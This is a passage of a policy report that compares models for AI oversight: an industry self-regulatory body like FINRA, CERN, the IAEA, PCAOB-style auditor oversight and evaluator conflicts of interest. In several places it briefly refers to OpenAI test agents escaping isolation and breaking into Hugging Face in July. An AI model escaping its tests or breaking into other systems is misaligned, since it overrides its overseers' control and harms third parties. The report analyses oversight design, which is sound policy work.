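Thomas thinks a self-regulatory organization (SRO) can be more independent than an agency. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, after a recent Supreme Court ruling, but could not dismiss the governors of a private non-profit. Under Thomas's plan, only the board could remove its governors, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

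The nondelegation doctrine reduces that independence because it requires an agency to approve the SRO's rules, and the president controls the agency's head. A president who wanted weak rules could have the agency reject strong ones or rewrite them. The agency could also veto new governors and refuse to approve the SRO's budget.

Thomas would limit the agency's power over rules by law. The agency could edit rules only on listed subjects, would have to give reasons, and could be challenged in court. It would also have to invite public comments before demanding a rule. These limits would slow a hostile administration and force it to act in public, which is more protection than CAISI has now. They would not stop an administration from leaving every new rule unapproved. The law could let technical updates take effect automatically after 60 days, as FINRA's minor changes do, but the agency would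 have to keep the power to suspend them.

### Capture with a dozen members

FINRA could lose any one of its 3,000 member firms, including a large one, and still operate. If all the firms paid equal fees, each would contribute about $430,000 a year, or 0.03% of the budget, though large firms actually pay far more. An AI regulator with 12 members paying equal fees would get over 8% of its budget from each, and in practice Google's or OpenAI's share could be several times larger. The regulator would also depend on its members for much of its expertise.

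Thomas answers that a small membership is easier to watch. Bernie Madoff was one of thousands of brokers and ran an enormous fraud for years, whereas journalists, officials and rival companies already closely study the leading AI developers. Developers would also want the self-regulatory organization to examine their rivals strictly. He thinks new companies would have little to fear from expensive rules because training a frontier model already costs billions.

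Rivalry between AI companies is only a partial safeguard. OpenAI would be happy to see the regulator catch Anthropic breaking a rule, but both might prefer to have no such rule and fewer audits. Some competitors are also partners. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, so the two could vote together on the regulator's board. Public attention did not help much in June either, because nobody outside OpenAI could see its test agents.

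Thomas sensibly proposes funding the SRO by charging companies that sell computing power. They would pass the cost on to their customers, so no developer could threaten to stop paying. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. The minimum is important because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the largest sellers of computing power, have their own stakes in AI.

### Too little law underneath

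Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, objected in September 2026 that an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) would have no existing statutes to build on. FINRA enforces federal securities laws as well as its own rules. Congress had banned fraud and required companies to publish their accounts before brokers began regulating themselves under the SEC, and courts have interpreted those laws for 90 years. When FINRA writes a rule about misleading advertisements, everyone knows roughly what "misleading" means. An AI SRO would have to decide for itself how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and private companies should not decide that for everyone else.

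Supporters can point to NERC, which got its powers from a single section of a long energy law. Congress could keep that section short because it told NERC to prevent something fairly specific, the uncontrolled failure of the power grid. An AI law could be similarly specific without listing every test. It could ban developers from running hacking agents without isolation, require them to report any escape, and name the catastrophes that the rules must make very unlikely. The SRO would work out what counts as good isolation and how to test it. Congress should not ask the industry to invent even these duties if it can't agree on them itself.

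A body that starts voluntarily, before Congress has acted, has the same weakness. It will write its first rules with no law to guide it, and Congress may later copy them because no others exist. That would give the companies a large influence over the statute.

### How power moves to the government agency

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has the opposite worry, because it expects the government to take over gradually. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". Repeated failures by the exchanges and brokers led Congress to expand the SEC's power in 1975, letting it review more of their rules and penalties, change rules it disliked, and enforce the law directly. Private staff still do most of the daily work, but they need permission for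 much more of it than before.

Cato admits that some of this was justified, but argues that an AI regulator with a broad mandate would develop the same way, because blocking a model could cost a company billions of dollars. Courts would require more appeals and more government approval, and the private body would lose the speed it was created to provide.

#### The SEC and the audit trail

A recent dispute over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders and trades, shows how this can happen. In May 2010 share prices in New York collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, the crash briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion. Regulators then needed months to reconstruct the events. The SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build and jointly run the database.

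Brokers did not start sending data to the Consolidated Audit Trail until June 2020, ten years after the flash crash. The exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay for the system, and a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's 2023 decision on how to divide the cost. Annual running costs had grown to nearly $250 million, and by 2026 the system had 29 owners.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take control. Exchanges and brokers would send much the same data directly to the agency or a contractor. Congress would provide the money, but the SEC would recover it through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which could pass the fees on to investors. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

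The SEC's takeover of something that private regulators used to run is not a power grab, so it supports Cato less than it first seems to. In an earlier consultation, both investors and market participants wanted the SEC to have more control. The SEC also shares the blame for the problems, because it ordered an expensive system for others to pay for. Under joint control, nobody had both the authority to decide and a strong reason to keep costs down. Changes that the SEC approved before the takeover cut annual costs by more than $100 million, so a firmer supervisor could probably have saved money years earlier.

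An AI law will need a similar database of incidents and near misses. The supervising agency should own it from the start and give the SRO and its examiners full access. The agency would then see a pattern across companies even if the SRO missed it, and developers couldn't spend ten years arguing over who should build it.

#### Several small regulators instead of one

To avoid a takeover, Cato would create several specialised bodies. One for hacking could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models were covered and set a minimum level of testing. Private bodies would write tests and perform audits, but only a government agency could punish a developer or keep a model off the market, unless a private body's decision to do so received a prompt official review.

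The division between testing and punishment is sensible and would avoid most of the trouble that FINRA had with Alpine. Splitting the work by subject is less convincing. The July attack began as a failure to control agents and became a break-in at another company, so it would not have fitted clearly within one specialist regulator's remit. Each body might have assumed that another was dealing with it. Developers could also look for the most lenient body, a risk that Cato recognises. The failure of 29 owners to run one database well is further evidence against dividing responsibility for a single model among several regulators.

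A single self-regulatory organisation (SRO) with separate teams for hacking, biology and loss of control would keep most of the benefits of specialisation. Its examiners could follow a problem from one subject into another without needing another organisation's permission. Cato's minimum level of testing would still be useful because it would stop the industry from weakening the tests without the government's agreement.

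## International research organisations and inspectorates

CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which often come up in debates about AI, answer to many governments, whereas FINRA answers to one. CERN is a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The IAEA, based in Vienna, checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes do not divert material to weapons. People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually want a large shared laboratory, while those who call for an "IAEA for AI" want inspectors with the right to enter the places where developers train models. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA eventually.

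### How CERN is governed and paid for

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), puts a council of member states in charge. Each state sends up to two delegates and has one vote. The council decides ordinary matters by simple majority. Approving the budget requires two-thirds of the states that vote, and appointing a director-general requires two-thirds of all member states. All members must agree to admit a new country or amend the treaty.

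Each state pays according to its average national income over three years. The 25 members owe 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026, according to CERN. Germany pays 20.4% of that, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.17%, though each has one vote in the council. Large contributors have more influence in the Finance Committee, which advises the council. Its recommendation on the 2025 annual report, for example, needed support from a majority of the states voting and from states that paid at least 51% of all contributions. A country that falls more than two years behind with its payments normally loses its vote.

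CERN's director-general serves for a fixed period, but two-thirds of the member states can vote to dismiss him or her earlier. The founding treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. Neither the British nor the American AI institute has such a guarantee. The treaty also bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

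CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) gives its income as 1,438 million francs, about $1.8 billion at the late-2025 exchange rate. CERN had the equivalent of roughly 2,680 full-time staff, along with 1,235 graduates and fellows and 441 students. CERN's *our people* reports that over 12,200 visiting scientists from more than 70 countries used the laboratory in 2017. Most of them work for universities at home.

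Physicists make up 23% of CERN's own personnel, according to CERN's *Be part of the journey*, and the rest are engineers, technicians and administrators. CERN's personnel build and run the machines, while visiting scientists do much of the research.

### How the IAEA inspects a country

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. Inspection then follows a routine:

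1. The government declares its nuclear plants, how they are laid out, and how much material each one holds.
2. Each plant records everything that enters and leaves, and the government sends the accounts to Vienna.
3. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material. They also install cameras and tamper-proof seals that keep working between visits.
4. The agency compares the accounts with what its inspectors found.
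5. The director-general reports to a board of 35 member states. If the board finds a country in breach, it reports the country to the UN Security Council.

The comparison in the fourth step is simple arithmetic:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 530 kg left. If inspectors find 528 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA's benchmark is 8 kg, roughly enough for a country to make a first bomb, so a 2 kg gap would probably be a measurement error. But a large plant may process 8,000 kg a year. A 1% error would come to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, which is why inspectors also need cameras and seals.

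The International Atomic Energy Agency has slightly under 300 inspectors. It also promotes nuclear power, and combining promotion with oversight helped to discredit the US Atomic Energy Commission. The conflict between the two roles is milder at the international agency because its inspectors look for secret weapons work, which doesn't help the nuclear industry.

#### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

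Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material where it should have been. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the right to go anywhere in the country to inspectors, who then discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier accounts had been broadly accurate, but they covered only what Iraq had chosen to declare.

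The board responded in 1992 by confirming that the agency could ask to inspect undeclared places. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives the agency much stronger powers.

| | Original agreements | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What a country declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of key equipment |
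| Where inspectors may go | Mostly agreed points in declared plants | Any building on a nuclear site, and other places if questions arise |
| Usual notice | One day to one week | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on the site |
| Samples | Mostly of declared material | Also dust from surfaces, which can contain traces of secret enrichment |

Each country decides whether to accept the protocol. More than 140 have, but Brazil and Argentina, which both have enrichment plants, have not.

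An AI body that inspected only the products on a developer's list would repeat the mistake in Iraq. OpenAI's list in June 2026 would not have included the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. Developers should also have to declare their large training runs and internal agents, and inspectors should be free to look for undeclared ones.

#### What happens when a country refuses

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's samples indicated several occasions. It asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The inspectors had done their job well, but they depended on others to act. The board reported the refusal to the Security Council in 1993, and the Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

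Countries can also object to particular inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew permission for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, who knew its enrichment plants well. OpenAI has a similar power over the outside assessors from Transluce, who need its approval. A developer should be able to tell the oversight body that an inspector has a conflict of interest, but the body should decide what to do about it.

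A national AI body would have a major advantage over the IAEA, which needs a country's consent to inspect it. A parliament can require companies to accept inspections, and courts and police can enforce them. This power would cover only companies within the country's jurisdiction. A British inspector could not force a laboratory in California to let them in, just as the IAEA could not force North Korea to open its waste sites.

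### Counting chips instead of plutonium

The closest AI equivalent of a plutonium account would cover computing power. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from few suppliers. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites research by Mauricio Baker suggesting that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control, if the agreements cover hardware and very large training runs.

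Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month they can supply 72 million chip-hours. If the company's records explain 95% of those hours, 3.6 million are missing. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for a chip of the early 2020s, the missing hours would allow:

3.6 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations

That is about a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold in several American bills. Someone who hid 5% of the computing each month would need more than a year and a half to reach the threshold, so even fairly rough accounts could reveal a secret training run of that size. Newer, faster chips would shorten the time.

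The accounts would not include undeclared chips. Wallsten cites a Financial Times investigation that found at least $1 billion worth of chips restricted by American export controls had reached China by July 2025. More efficient training methods would also let a hidden run achieve more with the same chips.

Chip accounts help even less when a developer is open about a run that goes wrong. OpenAI knew which chips its test agents were using in July, so an inspector who checked every chip-hour might have found nothing missing while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face. Chip accounts would help enforce a limit on training, especially between countries, but somebody would still have to examine what the models do.

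### What a national body can copy

CERN's most useful feature for a national AI body is its shared equipment. Few universities could afford a particle accelerator, so they bring their experiments to CERN's. Few could afford enough chips to test a frontier model thoroughly, or the security to protect it from theft. A national body could run one well-protected computing centre and let approved researchers from universities, hospitals and other public agencies test models there.

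The running costs would be considerable. CERN spent 593 million francs on infrastructure and services in 2025, about 42% of its total spending, and energy and water alone cost 91 million. If a government budgets for chips and researchers but not for electricians, security staff and software engineers, it will have an expensive facility that works poorly.

#### Visitors and fixed terms

CERN's theory department has only 22 full-time staff posts, but in 2025 it hosted 995 short-term visitors and 19 workshops and schools. The whole department cost 11.6 million francs. An AI body that cannot match a developer's salaries might still attract a professor as a visitor for three months, because the professor would keep a permanent job and get access to models that no university has.

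Visitors are less suitable for inspections. A researcher on leave from Google would have a financial interest in how strictly the body treats Google and its rivals, whereas a physicist who works at CERN for a summer has no such interest in the results of its experiments. The body could invite company researchers to improve its test methods but exclude them from decisions about any developer. Its permanent staff would have to run the inspections, partly because people who stay for three months rarely know where to look for a company's problems.

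Fixed terms help with the same risk, as rotation does for inspectors at American nuclear plants. The IAEA normally employs its professional staff for no more than seven years, with exceptions for skills that are hard to replace. But many are thinking about their next job by the fifth or sixth year. For an AI inspector, the best-paid next job would probably be with a developer, so a fixed term should come with a waiting period, with some pay, before joining one.

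#### Independent checking

Separate teams run CERN's two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. In 2012 both teams announced they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson, and physicists trusted the result much more because the two detectors agreed. CERN also has outsiders review its plans. A scientific committee and a separate cost panel examined its 2025 study for a proposed new collider.

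An oversight body could give its most important tests to two teams that don't see each other's results until both have finished. This would roughly double the cost of those tests, so it makes sense only for questions such as whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon. If the teams disagree, the body learns that its test is unreliable before basing a decision on it.

#### Money for several years

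CERN's council can set a minimum period for which every country participating in a project must stay in it, and a spending limit for that period. Once it has set these, it can change either one only if no participating country votes against the change. Physicists can therefore spend ten years building a machine without worrying each year that a country will stop paying.

A national parliament cannot bind its successors so firmly, but it can approve several years of funding at once. This would help an oversight body sign long contracts for computing and hire people who would not leave a secure job for one funded only until March. Multi-year funding does not guarantee good planning, though. CERN ended 2025 with an accumulated budget deficit of 220 million Swiss francs.

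### What does not carry over

CERN can publish everything because nobody can use a measurement of the Higgs boson to hurt people. An AI safety body will sometimes find a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, or learn that a model can design a dangerous virus. Publishing the details would help people who want to use the model to cause harm.

The IAEA is a better precedent. It sends its detailed reports on individual countries to its member governments and publishes a much shorter statement of its conclusions each year. An AI body could publish how it tests models and how serious its findings are, and withhold the instructions that would let a reader repeat an attack. Once the developer has fixed the fault, most of the reasons for secrecy disappear. The body should then release what it withheld, because officials can also use secrecy to hide their own mistakes.

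CERN's basis in agreement among states does not transfer to a national body either. Its authority comes from governments that chose to join and can leave. The nearest national equivalent would be a council of AI developers with one vote each, which would let the companies decide how strictly the body treated them. FINRA's history with its industry governors suggests that this would work badly. A national body gets its authority from a law passed by majority vote, which binds developers whether or not they support it.

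CERN's ban on military work helped countries that had recently been at war to trust each other, and it let CERN publish freely. The ban is harder to apply to a national AI safety body, because some of the most worrying uses of AI are military and much of the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons is in defence laboratories. A body that refused all contact with those laboratories would be worse at its job. The law could forbid it to develop weapons but let it use the laboratories' experts for testing.

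### Why a laboratory cannot also be the regulator

CERN's treaty gives it no authority over anyone outside the laboratory. It can't stop a physicist from publishing a theory that contradicts its measurements, and it doesn't need to, because its job is research. If an AI laboratory had the same legal position, companies could ignore any findings they disliked. The laboratory would also have to ask developers for their models, and might be left without access, as the British institute was for 17 days.

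A laboratory that cannot get the best models will be tempted to train its own, and there are good reasons to do so. Controlling a model's training makes it much easier for researchers to study how the model learns, and good researchers may leave if they have to work with two-year-old models. But training a frontier model costs billions. Politicians who have spent that much will want useful products and national prestige, and the laboratory's managers will want the next model to be bigger. These aims would make both groups poor judges of whether such models are safe.

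OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit. It found that it needed far more computing than donations could buy, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money. A public laboratory without shareholders would have the same need for computing.

CERN has its own attachment to large machines. In 2025 it spent 43 million francs on studies for the Future Circular Collider, its preferred next project, and about 3 million on each of two rival kinds of collider. European physicists had asked for this emphasis, so the difference isn't evidence of favouritism. But after years of unequal spending, the plans for the circular collider are bound to be further developed than the alternatives when CERN's next project is chosen.

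The simplest protection is a legal limit on what the oversight body's laboratory may build. The laboratory could train small models for research, but no model large enough that a private developer would be regulated for training it. If a government also wants a public frontier model, a different organisation should build it, and the oversight body should inspect that organisation as strictly as it inspects OpenAI.

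### Sentinel and the calls for a "CERN for AI"

In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, proposed a laboratory called Sentinel in *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain*. Sentinel would research and test safe AI, and would in time become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. The proposal's main argument was that nobody yet knew how to regulate advanced AI, so the regulator had to work unusually closely with researchers.

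That argument was good in 2023 and still is. Its weak point was the step from research to regulation, because developers would probably share less with a laboratory whose findings could lead to penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began five months later, does much of the research and testing planned for Sentinel but has no regulator attached.

Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separated the jobs more carefully. They described four possible institutions:

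- a commission of experts to establish what is known about the risks, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming;
- an organisation to set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do;
- a partnership between governments and companies to give poorer countries access to advanced AI;
- a safety project that would give leading researchers large amounts of computing and access to advanced models, with CERN as one precedent.

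The paper acknowledges two problems with the safety project. The project might pull safety researchers out of the companies, where they can influence a model while it is being built, and developers might refuse to share their models for commercial or security reasons. Part-time posts would reduce the first problem, although the researchers would then have a financial interest in their other employer. The second problem has proved more serious since 2023.

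In the paper's scheme, the IAEA and CERN are precedents for different institutions, but many later proposals lost that distinction. Wallsten cites a 2025 survey by Kevin Kohler of the Simon Institute, which found 14 proposals for a "CERN for AI", ranging from shared computing to international centres for safety testing. The most detailed came from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which wanted a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff. CERN has only slightly fewer staff, but the proposed budget is more than 20 times its annual income. Wallsten expects shared infrastructure on this scale to cause political fights over where it goes, who pays and who controls it.

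The European Commission has used the phrase "CERN for AI" mainly for efforts to build AI. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, applied it to planned public-private "gigafactories", very large computing centres meant to let European companies and scientists develop the largest models. In November 2025 the Commission launched a much smaller scheme called RAISE, a virtual institute to help scientists use AI in their research. Its pilot had €107 million, about 0.3% of the sum the Centre for Future Generations had asked for.

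Both plans may be good for European science and industry, but neither gives anyone the job of checking whether a model is safe. Someone who hears that Europe is building a CERN for AI could easily assume that one of them does. The gigafactories could still help with oversight if the Commission reserved a fixed share of their computing for the AI Office's tests.

### An endowed research institution

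Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, thinks most of these plans are premature because nobody understands AI competition well enough to design an institution to govern it. He wants a small research body that belongs to neither government nor industry. His precedent is the RAND Corporation, which became an independent non-profit in 1948. Its researchers developed many of the basic ideas of nuclear strategy, such as the importance of being able to retaliate after a surprise attack.

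The institution would have ten senior scholars and four junior ones, and would host 20 to 30 visitors a year for three to six months each. Including support staff, it would have 26 permanent employees and cost about $11.6 million a year, slightly more than the US government's AI centre gets. It would study questions such as whether safety policies change what companies do, when regulation makes things worse, and how countries could check that others keep their promises.

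AI companies and foundations would provide an endowment of $250 million. Donors could not take their money back, sit on the board or veto its decisions. The board that reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram is a precedent. Meta put $280 million into a trust for it and cannot withdraw the money. The institution would also be far from Washington and Brussels, so that its scholars would spend less time with the officials they study.

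Wallsten chose this form because the alternatives have failed in different ways. The British and American governments renamed and redirected their institutes. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although it was influential and had generous donors. Groups that depend on companies for income tend to produce advice that every member can accept.

The institution's finances would be tight. Spending 5% of the endowment each year would provide $12.5 million, which leaves a margin of less than $1 million. After a 20% fall in the markets, 5% would provide only $10 million, and the institution would have to cut its work or ask for donations, most obviously from AI companies. If those companies had funded the endowment with their own shares, its value would also depend on the industry's success, so the trustees should sell such shares immediately. The Santa Fe Institute,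 a research centre in New Mexico that Wallsten takes as a structural model, once hoped for an endowment of $300 million. Forty years later it still runs on $9–11 million a year and often has a deficit.

The founders could influence the institution even if they gave up all their rights on the first day. Wallsten points out that the people who create a body shape it most through its first appointments and its mandate. He nevertheless expects two or three frontier developers to be among the first donors. A panel of universities or scientific academies, rather than the founders, could choose the first board.

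He also believes that the institution would not need access to models or company data. That is plausible for research on competition between countries, but much less so for another of its planned tasks, establishing the facts after something has gone wrong. Without access, its scholars would have had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish about the July attack.

Wallsten accepts that existing institutions might adapt well enough, in which case his proposed institution would be a mistake, and that AI may be too varied a problem for any single theory. He would have outsiders judge the institution's usefulness, and would redesign or close it if it had not influenced any policy, regulation or company decision after five years.

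His research could take a decade or more, and governments can't wait that long to inspect companies whose agents have already escaped from tests. But they could do both at once, and an endowed institution would be well placed to study the oversight body itself. Daniel Carpenter was also an outsider when he studied the effect of the FDA's deadlines. The body is unlikely to look for its own mistakes, so the founding law could require it to give outside researchers its records of past decisions, with trade secrets removed.

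## Overseers of private auditors and accident investigators

METR, Apollo Research and a few other private groups now examine AI companies from the inside, but no public body decides who is qualified to do this or reviews their work. Until 2002, American accounting firms were in a similar position and inspected each other's work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) then took over the inspections. A government could add a similar board to any of the larger bodies described so far. It could also add an accident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which studies crashes but does not regulate the transport industry.

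### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must hire an accounting firm to audit their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding enormous debts, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

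The PCAOB registers accounting firms, writes the standards for audits, inspects firms and disciplines those that break the rules, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). It inspects a firm with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of the firm's audits, usually risky ones, then read the files and question the people who did the work. They check whether the auditors had enough evidence to declare the accounts sound.

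In 2023 inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence in 46% of the audits they examined. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, when it was 20% for the four largest firms. These rates overstate the problem, because inspectors look for audits likely to have deficiencies and an audit with too little evidence may still reach the right conclusion. But they are high for a profession that has been inspected for two decades. Nobody has comparable figures for AI evaluators.

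The PCAOB publishes the problems it finds in individual audits but not the clients' names. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm addresses them within a year. This gives firms a good incentive to fix problems quickly, and the same rule could work for AI evaluators.

Inspections lose much of their value if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of its audits that were due for inspection, with help from people it had hired from the PCAOB. Some of its staff then improved the files. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. An overseer of AI evaluators would have to guard its inspection plans at least as carefully as an overseer of auditors, since a leaked test could also end up in a model's training data.

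The PCAOB had roughly 900 staff in 2025. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026), and most of it comes from a compulsory fee. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of that fee and brokers pay $25.7 million. The accounting firms pay none of it, so they cannot threaten to withhold it. A similar body for AI evaluators would be far smaller, because the PCAOB oversees well over a thousand firms and there are perhaps a dozen capable AI evaluators. A few dozen people inside a larger oversight body could probably do the job.

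### Attempts to fold it into the SEC

In 2025 House Republicans tried to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. They put the change in a budget bill that could pass the Senate with a simple majority, but in June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the change didn't belong in such a bill. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left the next month, reportedly because SEC chairman Paul Atkins had asked her to.

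The SEC has since taken much more control of the PCAOB without a merger. In January 2026 it cut the board's budget by 9.4% and the chair's pay by 52%, then named a new chair, Jim Logothetis, and three new members. Logothetis had spent 40 years at the accounting firm EY. In March the SEC advertised for managers to run its own group investigating auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that this group may take over as the main enforcer.

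The law requires the PCAOB to keep its cases secret until it has decided them. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, complained that accounting firms drag out their cases so that the public hears nothing for years. The SEC doesn't have to keep its own cases secret until they are decided.

Other changes are harder to defend. According to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, the PCAOB proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality control. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August it planned to close the office that represents investors. It still enforces its rules, though. Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, describes new units set up in November, including one for "super intelligence", the administration's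 term for AI.

The SEC could do all this because it appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget every year. A 2010 Supreme Court ruling also lets it dismiss members at will. An overseer of AI evaluators with the same legal structure would be about as strict as the agency above it wanted.

### When the audited company pays

Before 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the securities they had built out of home loans. A triple-A grade meant that the agency considered investors almost certain to get their money back. A bank that expected a poor grade from Moody's could take the deal to Standard & Poor's or Fitch, and banks brought new deals every month. Moody's revenue from complex securities like these rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. In 2006 Moody's gave a triple-A grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83%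 of those securities.

The fees were one cause. Another was that the agencies' models assumed house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, which many people with no conflict of interest also believed. But an agency that discovered the mistake early would have lost business by acting on it.

Investors paid for ratings until about 1970. That avoided the conflict of interest, but once photocopiers were common, one investor could buy the ratings and share them with everyone. AI evaluations have the same difficulty, because the people who would benefit from an honest evaluation are mostly members of the public, who aren't going to buy one.

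The best evidence on how to fix auditors' conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams remeasured some of the chimneys at these plants, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus.

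Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Many auditors worked under both systems, which suggests that the incentives made the difference. But the experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Measuring soot and dust is also much easier than measuring whether an AI model would help someone make a virus.

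| Remedy | How it would work for AI | Where it exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The oversight body picks each developer's evaluator | Gujarat's pollution audits | There are few good evaluators to pick from |
| Rotation | The developer has to change evaluators after a fixed period | Company audits in the EU, normally after 10 years | Each new team has to learn the company from scratch |
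| Pooled fees | Developers pay a levy and the oversight body pays the evaluators | Gujarat's experiment; the PCAOB's own budget | Politicians can shrink the pool |

Rotating evaluators would do the least on its own, because the developer would still choose the next one, and every evaluator hoping to be chosen would have a reason to appear lenient. Rotation is also unpopular. American law requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, but lets the company keep the same firm. When the PCAOB suggested making companies change firms, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid it, and the PCAOB dropped the idea.

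Assigning auditors, instead of letting companies choose their own, also has strong opponents. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and banks still choose who rates their deals.

For AI, assigning evaluators and paying them from pooled fees would work best together. If the oversight body chose the evaluator but the developer negotiated the fee, the developer could still use the fee to pressure the evaluator. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic still chose it and could choose another evaluator next year. The Gujarat results also support repeating a sample of the evaluators' tests.

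### Which checks to leave to private firms

Even honest private evaluators may be the wrong people for some of the work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared who does the auditing in nine cases:

- the safety of civil aircraft;
- radio devices;
- medical software;
- companies' annual accounts;
- the risks of financial securities;
- large online platforms;
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants;
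- cybersecurity at government contractors;
- cybersecurity on the power grid.

For each case, they scored the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor would see. Public bodies did more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market, as in nuclear cybersecurity. Private firms did most of the work on radio devices and company accounts, where there is a lot to check and mistakes usually do less harm.

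From this they derived a rule with three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are serious or poorly understood, or the information is sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only when people understand the risks well and the test is standard.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could get them efficiently. A large number of audits is a reason to use private firms, provided they don't need to see secrets.
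3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues would have government staff take a direct part in tests that examine a model's internals or could reveal how to misuse it, such as tests for help with weapons. Private firms could check whether a company follows its own procedures and protects its systems against theft, and could run standard tests that need only ordinary access to the model. A public body would accredit these firms and punish bad work.

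This is a sensible division, but the study can't show that it would make anyone safer, because it describes who audits each industry without measuring how well the audits work. It counts aviation among the industries with heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX.

By one estimate, a public body in a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of people for auditing alone. Researchers compared the staff of existing regulators and scaled the numbers to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. They call the estimate a rough first attempt and admit that an industry's size is an imperfect guide to how many audits it needs.

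The number is plausible if, as they expect, some tests need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat. A body that checked six developers for four threats, with a separate team of 12 each time, would need 288 people. It could manage with fewer if the same team moved from one developer to the next, but developers might then have to wait.

### Laws and promises on AI audits

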